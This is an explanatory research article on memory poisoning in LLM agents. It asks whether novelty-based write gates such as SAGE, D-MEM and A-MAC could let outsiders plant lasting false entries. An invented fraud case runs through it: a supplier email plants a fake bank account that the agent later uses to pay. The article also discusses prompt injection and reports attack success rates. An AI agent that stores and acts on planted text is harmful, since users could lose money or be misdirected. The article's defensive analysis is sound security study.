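# Novelty-based memory in AI agents as a way to plant lasting content

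## How agent memory works and how outside text gets into it

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools such as email, a web browser or a code editor. A language model works from the text in its context window, which is the text it can take in at one time, and on its own it keeps none of that text after a session ends. Persistent memory is the information an agent keeps after a session and can use in later ones. Agents read a lot of text written by strangers, so some of what they keep comes from strangers too. In memory poisoning, someone deliberately causes an agent to store false or harmful content that affects its later behaviour. Some agents choose what to keep partly by how new or surprising it is, so an outsider can try to get content stored by making it seem new or surprising.

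Memory lets an agent use what it learned in earlier sessions. In *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, Du (2026) describes a debugging assistant that works on a large codebase for a week. Without memory, it has to relearn the directory layout every Monday and may retry a fix that crashed the build on Friday. Du also cites a result from MemoryArena, a benchmark whose tasks depend on one another across sessions. When researchers replaced an agent's active memory with only a long context window, task completion fell from over 80% to roughly 45%. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) notes that agents still need memory even with a bigger window, because nothing in the window carries over to the next session unless some mechanism saves it.

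The simplest form of saved material is a plain file of notes in the agent's workspace. Many systems instead keep short text entries, each with an embedding, which is a list of numbers that represents the text. Others keep a graph, in which the nodes stand for people, companies or things and the links stand for relations between them. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) groups all of these as discrete units that a person can inspect and edit, and separates them from memory in the model's weights (the numbers set during training) and in its internal working state. The difference matters for cleaning up after an attack because weights contain no individual fact that anyone could delete or trace to its source. *Selective Memory for Artificial Intelligence* (Zahn and Chana, 2026) gives this limitation as a reason to prefer discrete entries.

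Agent memory uses many of the same techniques as retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model looks up passages in a document collection before it answers. The main difference is that somebody else maintains the collection in classical RAG, while an agent's memory accumulates from its own activity. Hu and colleagues concede that this boundary has blurred.

### A store and two functions

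Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, describe a memory system with a store $M$, a write function $W$ and a retrieval function $R$. During a session the agent receives an input $U$, made up of the user's request and any document, web page or email that comes with it. The store then becomes

$$M' = M \cup W(U, M)$$

In a later session, with a new input $U'$, the language model $G$ produces its answer or action $y$ from that input and whatever the retrieval function returns:

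$$y = G(U', R(U', M'))$$

An attacker can get in through $U$ in the first equation, because it includes text that the user did not write. $W$ may be the model itself, calling a save tool, or a separate memory manager that watches the conversation and selects what to keep. Either way, the stored entry often differs from the source. Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026) emphasise in *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* that $W$ may summarise, compress, filter or reword what it takes in.

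An invented example illustrates the stages. A small firm uses an agent to handle its correspondence and invoices. In March, a fraudster sends the firm an email that appears to come from its paper supplier. Among ordinary news about prices, the email falsely says that the supplier has changed banks and gives a new account number. The firm's bookkeeper asks the agent for a summary, and the agent provides one. The write stage occurs in the same session, when $W$ saves an entry with the supplier's "new" account.

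Six weeks later the bookkeeper, who has since deleted the email, asks the agent to pay the supplier's latest invoice. In the retrieve stage, $R$ searches the store for entries relevant to the request and returns them, including the false account number. In the use stage, $G$ uses the request, the invoice and the remembered account number to prepare a transfer to the fraudster.

This can fail at any step. $W$ might discard the bank detail as unimportant, or a summary might omit the number. An older, genuine entry might outrank the false one at retrieval. The agent might also notice that the invoice shows a different account, and ask about it. Zang and colleagues give a similar example from software. A documentation page falsely names an attacker's server as the official mirror for a package, and the agent saves this as an installation note. Weeks later, it recommends the server to someone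 who wants to deploy the package.

### How a memory system measures similarity

The retrieval function needs some way to tell which entries bear on a request. For stores that keep embeddings, the basic method is closeness between lists of numbers, according to the survey *From Storage to Experience* (2026). A separate model turns each text into an embedding, and its training places texts with similar meanings close together. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two embeddings $a$ and $b$:

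$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Many systems first scale every embedding to length one. The denominator in the formula is then 1, so the similarity is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two embeddings (Wang, Brahma and Henao, 2026, *SAGE*).

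Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the bookkeeper's payment request has the embedding (0.8, 0.6), the entry about the supplier's bank account has (0.6, 0.8), and an entry about the bookkeeper's preferred train seat has (−0.6, 0.8). The request and the bank entry score 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96. The request and the seat entry score 0.8 × (−0.6) + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. A retriever that returns the best matches will return the bank entry.

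This calculation doesn't depend on whether an entry is true. The genuine account and the false one differ by a few digits, so their embeddings will probably be very close together, and either may rank first. Some assistants don't search their memories at all. According to Pulipaka and colleagues, ChatGPT places every stored memory in the context window, so it recalls everything it has stored.

A system can run the same similarity calculation when writing to memory, comparing a candidate entry with everything already in the store and treating low similarity as a sign that the entry is new.

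### Prompt injection, and what storage adds to it

Prompt injection is one way to get an email saved to an agent's memory. It happens when the agent treats text in the material it reads as an instruction and follows it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the example of a recruitment system in which the operator instructs a model to score whether a CV meets the requirements. The CV goes into the same prompt as the operator's instructions, so an applicant can also instruct the model by writing an order into the CV. CyberScoop quotes an NCSC official as saying that current models do not enforce "a security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt".

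The fraudster's email could include an instruction of this kind, telling the agent to save the bank details. It could also just state the false account number and rely on the write policy, the rule or model judgement that decides what enters the store, to save it. Pulipaka and colleagues tested the first method, using an instruction pattern they optimised to make the writer save a chosen memory. The second method bears more directly on novelty. A novelty gate is a write policy that favours inputs unlike what the system has already stored or predicted, and it can consist of just a score and a threshold. Such a gate does not follow instructions, so it can admit a false entry without any injection.

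An ordinary prompt injection can do harm only while the malicious text is in the context window. Once the content is in the memory store, it can do harm without the email that delivered it. Lin and colleagues observe that an agent can recall a poisoned entry in an indefinite number of later sessions. The attacker doesn't have to be present for those sessions or know what else is in the store. *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), from OWASP, a nonprofit that catalogues software security risks, cites Cisco researchers' finding that a routine developer workflow in the coding agent Claude Code could turn into persistent prompt injection.

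The delay also makes the attack harder to catch. A filter that examines one session at a time gets only a plausible email in March and only a normal payment request six weeks later. Pulipaka and colleagues warn that a defence cannot intervene in real time when the memory manager runs after the conversation, as in the open-source system Mem0, because by then the agent has already taken in the hostile content.

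Storage can also change how trustworthy a statement looks. In Lin and colleagues' PASB experiment, a user makes a claim in one session and the researchers test the agent in a fresh one. The stored notes sometimes expressed the claim more confidently than the user had. When the researchers edited the notes, the agents relied on the claim less. In the supplier case, "an email mentioned a new account" could become "the supplier's account is...". Unless the system also keeps provenance (a record of where the entry came from and how it changed), the agent can't tell the difference later.

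### Three success rates

Researchers measure poisoning attacks with three rates, one for each stage. The injection success rate is the share of attempts in which the agent stores the planted content. The retrieval success rate is the share in which it recalls that content, and the attack success rate is the share in which the content changes its answer or action. The names and denominators of these rates vary between papers, and the differences in denominators cause more trouble.

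Pulipaka and colleagues compute each rate among the cases that passed the stage before. Retrieval counts only planted memories that the agent did store, and use counts only those it did recall. Rates of this kind have to be multiplied to give the success of the whole attack:

$$P(\text{whole attack}) = P(\text{stored}) \times P(\text{recalled} \mid \text{stored}) \times P(\text{acted on} \mid \text{recalled})$$

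Suppose the fraudster sends the supplier email to 100 firms that use the same agent. With an injection rate of 0.9, 90 agents store the false account. With a retrieval rate of 0.5, 45 of those recall it when the invoice comes. With a use rate of 0.6, 27 of those prepare the transfer. The whole attack succeeds at a rate of 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.27, well below the lowest of the three rates.

In Pulipaka and colleagues' agent tests, when the later task was related to the planted memory, GPT-5.4 stored the memory in 81.0% of cases, recalled 90.1% of what it had stored and acted on 86.3% of what it had recalled. All three steps succeeded in 63.0% of cases. The rate for one step can greatly overstate how often the whole sequence succeeds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted on a planted memory in 60% of related agent tasks when the researchers gave it the memory directly, but all three steps succeeded in only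 3% of attempts because the model seldom stored the memory.

Lin and colleagues give another example, an attack called InjecMEM: 76.6% success among cases where the agent retrieved the planted entry, and 35.6% overall.

Zang and colleagues report average rates of 76.1% for writing, 94.2% for retrieval and 73.4% for use. The final rate already covers the whole chain, so the whole attack succeeds 73.4% of the time. Multiplying the three rates would give about 53%, which is wrong because the rates are not conditional. Zang and colleagues count a retrieval whenever any memory derived from the planted text comes back, even if the malicious part did not survive the writing.

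Rates from separate experiments can't be safely combined, because each stage works on what the previous one produced. When Zang and colleagues placed the text of four earlier attacks directly in the memory store, retrieval succeeded 93.1% of the time, compared with 77.9% after a memory writer had processed the text.

### Why systems choose what to store

Without a write policy, an agent could save everything, which Du calls "almost always wrong" because small talk, greetings and repeated confirmations make retrieval less precise. Saving everything also costs money. Wang and colleagues point out that systems such as Mem0 call a language model on every batch of candidate facts, whether or not the facts are new, which makes writing to memory the main expense.

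More memory can make an agent worse at its job. In *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026), an agent that stored everything improved at first, but its success rate then levelled off and fell as the store grew, and retrieval took far more resources. Zahn and Chana built a test with 10 correct facts and 40 distractors that resembled the questions. A language model answered 13.3% of the questions correctly with all 50 items in the store, and 100% when a gate admitted only 12 to 14 of them. This is weak evidence that filtering by novelty helps, because the test was tiny and synthetic and the gate relied mainly on each source's reputation.

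Reddy (2026), in *Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, found that selection mattered much less. On clean runs of ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, the differences between limited-memory policies were within the margin of error. Selection did matter when Reddy made 75% of the writes distractors. The share of useful entries among the top five results then fell from 20.2% to 12.4% for a store that kept everything, but only from 16.9% to 16.6% for the selective one. The benefit of selection therefore depends on how many distractors the agent encounters, and an agent that reads email and the open web will presumably encounter many.

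Novelty is an obvious criterion for this job, since a second copy of a fact adds clutter but no information. Du lists novelty and task relevance as ways to rank candidate entries, and the write gate in *Learning What to Retain* (2026) admits a record only if it is relevant to the task and new relative to existing records.

When an agent favors novel text for storage, an outsider can make text more likely to be stored by writing something that differs from what the agent has probably seen. This gives false claims an advantage over true ones, which the agent may already have stored. For example, the store may already hold a supplier's real account number, but it won't hold one that a fraudster has just made up.

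It is unclear how much this matters in practice. Experiments have shown that outsiders can plant false memories in agents, and unfamiliar text gets a higher score on any measure based on distance from stored entries, whoever wrote it. But no known experiment has attacked a novelty gate directly, so it is still conjecture that an attacker could reliably exploit such a score in a working agent. The supplier email, for example, might fail if the store already holds many entries about the supplier's invoices and payments. Those entries would be very similar to the false claim, and a gate that checks only similarity might discard the claim as a duplicate.

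## How text memories score novelty

Whether a novelty gate would store the fraudster's email or discard it as a duplicate depends on how the gate computes novelty. Three write policies from 2026 have published formulas: SAGE, D-MEM and A-MAC. All three begin with the cosine similarity between a new piece of text and the entries already in the store. In SAGE, novelty alone decides what happens next. D-MEM multiplies novelty by a language model's judgement of how useful the text will be, and A-MAC adds novelty to four other scores. (Some other systems compute surprise inside a neural network, from the network's own errors.)

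### SAGE

Wang and colleagues designed SAGE mainly to reduce the number of calls to a language model. A model still extracts candidate facts from the conversation, but a formula then assigns each candidate one of three operations. ADD stores it as a new entry. NOOP ("no operation") drops it. UPDATE passes it to a language model, which merges it with an existing entry.

The simplest measure of novelty would be the distance to the nearest stored entry. Wang and colleagues think this misses something. Two candidates can be equally close to their nearest entry while one sits in a crowd of similar entries and the other sits beside a single isolated one. They want the candidate in the crowd to count as less novel, because the store covers its subject better. SAGE therefore uses kernel density estimation, a statistical method that measures how crowded the area around a point is by adding up a contribution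 from every known point. For a candidate embedding $c$ and $N$ stored embeddings $m_i$, all of length one, the density score is

$$s(c) = \frac{1}{\kappa}\,\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\kappa\,(m_i \cdot c)}\right)$$

The product $m_i \cdot c$ is the cosine similarity. The exponential gives close entries much more weight than distant ones, and $\kappa$ (kappa) sets how much more. Taking the logarithm and dividing by kappa brings the result back to the scale of cosine similarity, from −1 to 1. SAGE then turns the score round so that larger numbers mean "more novel":

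$$\nu(c) = \frac{1 - s(c)}{2}$$

The route depends on a threshold $\tau$ and a margin $\delta$, which Wang and colleagues set at 0.025:

$$\text{route}(c) = \begin{cases} \text{ADD} & \text{if } \nu(c) \ge \tau + \delta \\ \text{UPDATE} & \text{if } \tau \le \nu(c) < \tau + \delta \\ \text{NOOP} & \text{if } \nu(c) < \tau \end{cases}$$

For example, if a store has three entries, a kappa of 10 and a threshold of 0.10, candidates with a novelty between 0.10 and 0.125 go to a model for merging. A candidate with similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 to the three entries contributes $e^9$, $e^8$ and $e^7$. Their mean is about 4,060, its natural logarithm is 8.31, and dividing by 10 gives a density score of 0.831. The novelty is (1 − 0.831)/2, or about 0.08.

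| Similarities to the three entries | Density score | Novelty | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 | 0.83 | 0.08 | NOOP: SAGE drops it |
| 0.85, 0.75, 0.6 | 0.78 | 0.11 | UPDATE: a model merges it |
| 0.1, 0, −0.1 | 0.03 | 0.48 | ADD: SAGE stores it with no routing call to a model |

The crowding effect appears if the top candidate's closest similarity stays at 0.9 but its similarities to the other two entries are 0. Its novelty rises to 0.105, and SAGE now sends it for merging.

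In the supplier story, suppose the store already held the genuine account number and two other notes about paying that supplier. The entry with the false account number could then have similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 to those three entries, and SAGE would drop it. If the three entries were about train seats and office hours instead, SAGE would add the false entry directly to the store.

A kappa of 10 keeps the arithmetic readable, but SAGE would usually arrive at a much larger value. It estimates kappa from the store, using the length $\bar R$ of the average stored embedding and the number $d$ of numbers in each embedding:

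$$\hat\kappa \approx \frac{\bar R\,(d - \bar R^2)}{1 - \bar R^2}$$

When the stored embeddings point in similar directions, $\bar R$ is near 1 and kappa is large. For the middle candidate in the table, with embeddings of 384 numbers (a common size), kappa would be above 600. At that value the nearest entry dominates the sum, so the candidate's novelty falls to just under 0.08 and SAGE drops it instead of merging it. The density score is at most $\log(N)/\kappa$ below the highest similarity. With 1,000 entries and a kappa of 360, this limit is about 0.02, so SAGE would behave much like the nearest-entry rule it was meant to improve on. Wang and colleagues don't test SAGE against that rule.

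The threshold moves too. SAGE computes a target from the density $\rho$ of the store, which is the number of entries divided by a measure of the volume they occupy:

$$\tau^* = 0.025 + 0.25\,e^{-2\rho}$$

The target threshold falls from 0.275 at a density of 0 to 0.10 at a density of 0.6 and 0.03 at a density of 2. SAGE lowers it because almost any candidate lies near something in a crowded store, and a fixed threshold would reject too many useful facts. At each step, the threshold is set to 90% of its previous value plus 10% of the new target, which prevents sudden jumps when one message adds several entries. At the floor of 0.025, SAGE drops only candidates with a density score above 0.95, and stores anything at 0.90 or below without asking a model to merge it. Once its store is dense, SAGE therefore filters out little more than near-duplicates.

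When the store is empty, SAGE has no similarities to average, so it sends every candidate to ADD. The gate in *Learning What to Retain* leaves out the novelty term when memory is empty, but the first record must still be relevant to the task.

### What SAGE achieved on LoCoMo

Wang and colleagues tested SAGE on LoCoMo, a benchmark of ten long dialogues between two speakers. Each dialogue has roughly 600 turns and around 200 questions about what the speakers said. The main measure is token-F1, which scores the word overlap between the system's answer and the correct one, here from 0 to 100. They compared SAGE with Mem0, in which a language model made the routing decisions.

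SAGE had a higher average F1 than Mem0 with all seven small open-weight models. Its lead ranged from 0.03 points with Qwen2.5-1.5B, effectively a tie, to 2.41 with Llama-3.2-1B. With the stronger GPT-4o-mini, SAGE scored slightly lower than Mem0, at 36.69 against 36.91. It trailed most on questions about when things happened, where a grading model gave it 35.4 and Mem0 42.7.

The savings are more convincing than the quality results. With GPT-4o-mini, SAGE reduced the cost of writing the whole benchmark to memory from $1.24 to $0.36, and the time from 39.3 to 15.7 minutes. Model calls fell by only 29%, because both systems need the same 1,696 calls to extract facts. Wang and colleagues report that calls fell by 29–42% on seven of their eight models, excluding one on which Mem0's router mostly produced unreadable output. But in their full table, calls fell by only 4% on one of those seven,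 Qwen2.5-1.5B.

SAGE's lead is also over a method that Mem0 has since replaced. The Mem0 that Wang and colleagues describe could add, update or delete entries. In April, Mem0 (2026) announced a new algorithm that only adds them, according to Mem0's *Platform* migration guide. Mem0 reports that its LoCoMo score rose from 71.4 to 92.5 with the change, though these scores aren't comparable with the F1 scores above.

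In a side experiment, Wang and colleagues replaced the moving threshold with fixed ones and ran Qwen2.5-3B on a fifth of LoCoMo. A threshold of 0.10 gave an F1 of 32.35, slightly better than the moving threshold's 31.15. The score fell to 27.43 at 0.15, 18.19 at 0.20, and 4.81 at 0.30. The decline was much milder with Qwen2.5-1.5B, which answered poorly at every setting. Many of the facts people later asked about seem not to have been very novel when they came up, so a usable novelty gate has to be fairly permissive, because one that requires high novelty throws those facts away.

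A simpler version of SAGE can act as a gate for another memory system, dropping any candidate with a density score above 0.572. Wang and colleagues tried it with A-Mem, which builds a network of linked notes and has a model revise old notes as new ones arrive. The gate skipped about 16–18% of A-Mem's write calls. According to the paper's introduction, this changed F1 by no more than 0.5%, but the results include losses of 1.27 and 1.44 points.

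Wang and colleagues acknowledge that SAGE inherits the faults of its embeddings. Two different facts with similar embeddings can look like duplicates, and SAGE may drop one of them. A reworded copy of an old fact can have a dissimilar embedding and be accepted as new.

### D-MEM

SAGE cannot favour a useful fact over a useless one if both are equally novel. *D-MEM* (Song and Xin, 2026) adds a judgement of usefulness. Song and Xin built D-MEM because A-Mem puts every message, however trivial, through its full process of writing, linking and revising notes. D-MEM gives each user message a score that determines how much processing it receives. They call this score reward prediction error, a neuroscience term for the gap between the reward an animal expects and the one it gets. Neuroscientists associate this gap with dopamine, which the name D-MEM refers to.

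D-MEM's surprise term starts with the highest cosine similarity $S$ between the message and any stored entry. Song and Xin point out that the raw number is a poor guide, because many embedding models give even unrelated texts a similarity above 0.7. They therefore compare $S$ with the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of recent similarity scores, and squeeze the result into the range from 0 to 1:

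$$\text{Surprise} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}, \qquad z = \frac{\mu - S}{\sigma}$$

A message exactly as similar to the stored memories as recent messages were has a surprise score of 0.5. Song and Xin call this score "information entropy" in places, but the formula uses only similarity, not entropy.

Utility comes from a short call to a language model, which sorts the message into one of three classes: transient, relevant for days or weeks, or relevant for months or longer. Transient messages get a utility of 0, and the model gives the others a number up to 1. The final score is

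$$\text{RPE} = \min\bigl(1,\; \text{Utility} \times (\text{Surprise} + 0.4)\bigr)$$

and it is 0 whenever utility is below a set minimum. The 0.4 is a safety net. Without it, a useful but entirely expected fact would score close to 0 and disappear.

Scores below 0.3 lead to SKIP, and nothing enters the main memory. Scores from 0.3 up to 0.7 lead to CONSTRUCT_ONLY, where the system writes a note to a short-term buffer but doesn't link it to older notes. Scores of 0.7 or more trigger FULL_EVOLUTION, where the system links the new note to the graph and a model revises old notes to fit.

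Suppose recent similarities have a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.10, and the bookkeeper sends the agent three messages. The utilities are invented.

| Message | Closest similarity | Surprise | Utility | Score | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm is moving to Portugal | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.9 | 1.00 (capped from 1.15) | FULL_EVOLUTION |
| Invoices go out on Fridays, as usual | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.9 | 0.47 | CONSTRUCT_ONLY |
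| A pigeon has just flown into the office | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | SKIP |

The pigeon message is the most surprising of the three, but D-MEM skips it because multiplying its surprise by a utility of 0 gives a score of 0. An earlier version of D-MEM added surprise and utility instead of multiplying them, and it skipped only 9.6% of messages in a noisy test.

Song and Xin give a direct contradiction of an earlier assumption as a typical case for the top tier. But a contradiction usually resembles the fact it contradicts, as the false account number resembles the genuine one, so it is hard for a contradiction to score high enough under the formula. Even with a utility of 1, a message needs a surprise of at least 0.3 to reach the top tier. In the example above, this means a closest similarity of no more than about 0.78. At a similarity of 0.90, the new account number scores 0.52 and falls in the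 middle tier, so D-MEM stores it and leaves the old number unchanged.

A contradiction can still reach the top tier if its wording differs a lot from that of the stored fact, or if recent messages have been unusually close to the store. Song and Xin give no separate results for contradictions, so it is unclear how often D-MEM detects them.

Nearly everything looks surprising when the store is almost empty, so for a set number of opening messages, D-MEM sends anything that scores above 0.3 to the middle tier. It keeps the raw text of skipped messages in a separate "shadow buffer" and passes it to the model when a search of the main memory finds nothing convincing. Text that fails the gate can therefore still influence an answer for a while.

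### LoCoMo-Noise

Song and Xin tested D-MEM on LoCoMo-Noise, their noisier version of LoCoMo. They had GPT-4o-mini write filler, such as acknowledgements, brief status updates and off-topic remarks, and added it to the dialogues until filler made up 75% of the turns. D-MEM used 319,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process and providers charge for), while A-Mem used 1.65 million. D-MEM's F1, here on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.369, compared with 0.336 for A-Mem.

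The gate seems to account for most of the token savings but not for the better answers. Song and Xin also tested a version with the same routing but without the keyword search and shadow buffer they added later. It had an F1 score of 0.324, slightly below A-Mem's, and used 531,000 tokens, a saving of 68%. The improvement in F1 therefore came from better retrieval.

The gate filtered noise badly, skipping 53.9% of the real turns and only 43.2% of the synthetic ones. Song and Xin explain that some of the generated noise was plausible enough for the model to rate it as mildly useful, while many real turns were small talk. But the gate also discarded plain facts, such as a person's occupation. On the original LoCoMo, without added noise, D-MEM's F1 on questions about a single fact was 21.6%, compared with 44.7% for A-Mem. D-MEM did much better than A-Mem on questions that require combining several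 facts, scoring 42.7% to A-Mem's 27.0%. Song and Xin suggest lowering the skip threshold from 0.3 to 0.2 to recover the lost facts, but didn't test this.

A usefulness check may not reliably protect a novelty gate. In D-MEM, a language model does this check by quickly classifying one message at a time, and it let through more than half of a stream of invented remarks that nobody had designed to get past it.

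### A-MAC

In A-MAC, novelty has a smaller part. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Memory Admission Control for LLM Agents*, score each candidate on five factors between 0 and 1 and add them up with weights that sum to 1:

$$S(m) = w_1 U + w_2 C + w_3 \mathcal{N} + w_4 R + w_5 T$$

- Utility $U$ is a language model's rating of how likely the information is to help later.
- Confidence $C$ is the word overlap between the candidate and the part of the conversation that best supports it.
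- Novelty $\mathcal{N}$ is 1 minus the highest cosine similarity to any stored entry.
- Recency $R$ halves about every 69 hours after someone mentioned the information.
- Type prior $T$ comes from hand-written rules that favour lasting information, such as preferences and facts about identity, over passing states.

A-MAC admits a candidate if its total score reaches a threshold. Zhang and colleagues tried many combinations of weights and thresholds on labelled conversations and settled on a threshold of 0.55.

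"Confidence" guards against details that the model made up while extracting a memory, because invented details have no match in the conversation. It doesn't measure whether a statement is true, so if the false account number appears word for word in the conversation, its confidence is 1.

Suppose all five factors have an equal weight of 0.2, which is simpler than using the fitted weights, and the false account number has a utility of 0.9, a confidence of 1, a recency of 1 and a type prior of 0.5. Its similarity to the closest stored entry is 0.9, so its novelty is 0.1. The total is 0.2 × (0.9 + 1 + 0.1 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.70, which is above 0.55. If the store held nothing about the supplier and the novelty were 0.6, the total would be 0.80. The higher novelty raises the score, but the false entry would be stored in both cases.

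A-MAC then checks an admitted candidate for conflicts by looking for a stored entry with a similarity above 0.85 but different content. The entry with the genuine account number would probably fit these criteria. If the new candidate has the higher score, A-MAC replaces the old entry with a merged version. If the candidate has the lower score, the system keeps the higher-scoring version according to the paper's description, but the paper's algorithm adds the candidate as a separate entry.

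Neither version checks which of the two entries is true. The algorithm also doesn't specify whether the old entry keeps its original score. If A-MAC recalculates that score, recency will lower it for the genuine account, because a month-old entry has a recency below 0.001.

Zhang and colleagues evaluated A-MAC on whether it admitted the right candidates, so their F1 measures something different from the F1 scores for SAGE and D-MEM. A-MAC scored 0.583 and A-Mem scored 0.541. A-MAC admitted 97.2% of the candidates worth keeping, but only 41.7% of what it admitted was worth keeping. In the tests used to set the threshold, it admitted 83% of candidates.

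They also removed each factor in turn to see how much it contributed on this task. Without the type prior, a set of simple rules about the kind of information, F1 fell by 0.107. That is nearly four times the drop without novelty (0.028), which was a little larger than the drops without utility (0.023), confidence (0.015) or recency (0.013).

These results need some caution. Zhang and colleagues describe LoCoMo as 30 conversations of 15 to 40 turns, including technical support, which doesn't match the ten long personal dialogues that Wang and colleagues used. Zhang and colleagues also split the same number of test cases into personal and professional conversations, with F1 scores of 0.482 and 0.338. The F1 for a whole set must lie between the scores for its two parts, so 0.583 can't come from the same decisions.

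### The same sentence under three policies

The three systems can each treat the same sentence differently. The table shows how each one handles the false account number in the worked examples, where the genuine account is in the store at a similarity of 0.9.

| | SAGE | D-MEM | A-MAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure of novelty | How crowded the store is around the text | Closest entry, compared with recent messages | Closest entry |
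| Other factors in the score | None | A model's judgement of usefulness | Usefulness, overlap with the conversation, age, type of information |
| False account number | Drops it as a duplicate (novelty 0.08) | Writes it to the short-term buffer (score 0.47, at a utility of 0.9) | Admits it (score 0.70), then treats it as a conflict |
| Empty store | Stores every candidate | Has a special rule for the opening messages | Novelty has no defined value |

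SAGE gives the safest result here, but only because the store already covers the subject. It would drop a genuine change of account just as readily. None of the three formulas has a term for who wrote the text.

No one has tested any of the three against an attacker. The "adversarial" questions in the evaluations come from LoCoMo and test whether a system recognises that the dialogue doesn't contain the answer. Wang and colleagues left those questions out. Song and Xin included them, and D-MEM scored higher than A-Mem on them in the noisy test (0.412 against 0.388), but that isn't evidence that D-MEM resists memory poisoning.

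*MemPoison* (2026), a study of attacks on agent memory, includes "memory novelty" among its defences, as a filter that looks for outliers when the agent writes to memory. Such a filter treats an entry far from everything in the store as suspicious, whereas SAGE treats it as a good candidate.

### What widely used products document

Novelty scores may be rare outside research. The documentation for four widely used memory products describes checks for duplicates and general instructions to save useful information, but no numerical score or threshold for novelty. The companies may use unpublished rules.

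Google's Memory Bank, a service for developers who build agents, comes closest to scoring novelty. According to Google Cloud's *Generate memories*, the service first extracts information that fits a list of topics, such as personal details, preferences and important outcomes. It then compares this information with existing memories. If nothing overlaps, it creates a new entry, which the documentation describes as "a novel concept that wasn't captured by existing memories". Novelty therefore affects what happens to information only after it has passed the topic filter.

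Memory Bank can also delete an existing memory when new information contradicts it, so a false claim from the fraudster could erase a correct memory. However, it ignores the results of tool calls when it generates memories. An email that the agent fetched with a tool would therefore not count as source material, though the agent's written summary of the email might.

Mem0 looks up related memories before it extracts facts, to avoid storing the same fact twice, but it doesn't give unusual facts extra weight. Since the April change, Mem0 no longer overwrites or deletes entries on its own, so a false account number would be stored alongside the genuine one. It also now stores facts from the agent's own statements with the same weight as facts from the user. In the supplier story, those statements would include the agent's summary for the bookkeeper.

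In Claude Code, the model chooses what to save. According to Anthropic, it bases this on whether the information would be useful in a future conversation, and it skips anything it can work out from the code or find in the project's instruction files. Skipping what is already available is a kind of novelty judgement, but there is no published formula for it.

OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* is even vaguer about what gets remembered. ChatGPT saves details that the user asks it to remember or that it classes as "useful context", and it updates what it draws from past chats based on what is "most useful to remember".

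An attacker who targets a product like this has little reason to make a message unlike everything in the store, because a message that looks useful is probably enough. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) lists write policies without precise boundaries as a separate weakness, since they can lead the model to save content that merely seems relevant or important.

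## Surprise as a signal for changing model weights and robot memory

Gates such as SAGE compare a new text with stored entries. A neural network can instead measure surprise by its prediction error, the gap between what it predicted and what it received. Some systems use this error to decide how much to change a network's weights, and others to decide which moments a robot should record.

### Titans

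*Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025) describes a family of language models that contain a second, smaller network as a long-term memory. This network stores information by changing its weights while the model reads, whereas an ordinary model's weights stay fixed after training.

The model turns each token $x_t$ into two lists of numbers, a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$. When the memory network $\mathcal{M}$ receives the key, it should return the value, much as a phone book gives a number for a name. Its loss is the squared gap between what it returns and the correct value:

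$$\ell(\mathcal{M}; x_t) = \lVert \mathcal{M}(k_t) - v_t \rVert^2$$

Behrouz and colleagues measure surprise by the gradient of the loss, $\nabla\ell$, which shows how strongly the loss depends on each of the memory's weights. The weights hardly change when the memory already predicts the value well, because the gradient is close to zero, but they change a lot when the prediction is bad and the gradient is large. There is no threshold, so every token changes the memory at least slightly.

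The simplest update would subtract a multiple of the gradient from the weights. But after several surprising tokens the gradient can become very small, and the memory may then miss important information that comes next. Behrouz and colleagues argue that a surprising event holds a person's attention for a while, so that the person remembers the whole episode. They imitate this with momentum, which carries part of each change over to the next token, and they add a forgetting term:

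$$S_t = \eta_t S_{t-1} - \theta_t \nabla \ell(\mathcal{M}_{t-1}; x_t)$$

$$\mathcal{M}_t = (1-\alpha_t)\,\mathcal{M}_{t-1} + S_t$$

Here $S_t$ is the change at token $t$, $\theta_t$ sets how much the current token's surprise counts, $\eta_t$ sets how much of the last change carries over, and $\alpha_t$ sets how much of the old memory fades. The model computes $\theta_t$, $\eta_t$ and $\alpha_t$ from the text as it reads, so it can cut the carry-over when the subject changes by setting $\eta_t$ near 0.

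Suppose $\eta$ is 0.8 and $\theta$ is 0.1, and treat the gradient as a single number. A surprising token with a gradient of −10 changes the memory by 1.0. The next token is dull, with a gradient of −1, and would change the memory by only 0.1 on its own. But 80% of the previous change carries over, so the memory changes by 0.9, nine times as much as it would have without the surprise before it.

That doesn't mean it stores the dull token nine times as well, because a real gradient has a direction as well as a size, and the part carried over keeps the direction set by the surprising token. This helps store the text that follows only if storing that text requires similar changes to the weights. Otherwise it mostly reinforces the surprising token. Behrouz and colleagues conclude that the model memorises tokens "close to surprising tokens", but their component tests can't confirm this because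 they measure overall performance. Removing momentum lowered accuracy on a long-context test from 92.7% to 87.1%, and removing forgetting lowered it to 85.6%.

### ATLAS and an independent reimplementation

Behrouz, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, object that Titans memorises individual tokens and can miss their context. Their memory instead minimises the loss over a window of the last $c$ tokens:

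$$\min_{\mathcal{M}} \sum_{i=t-c+1}^{t} \gamma_i\, \lVert \mathcal{M}(k_i) - v_i \rVert^2$$

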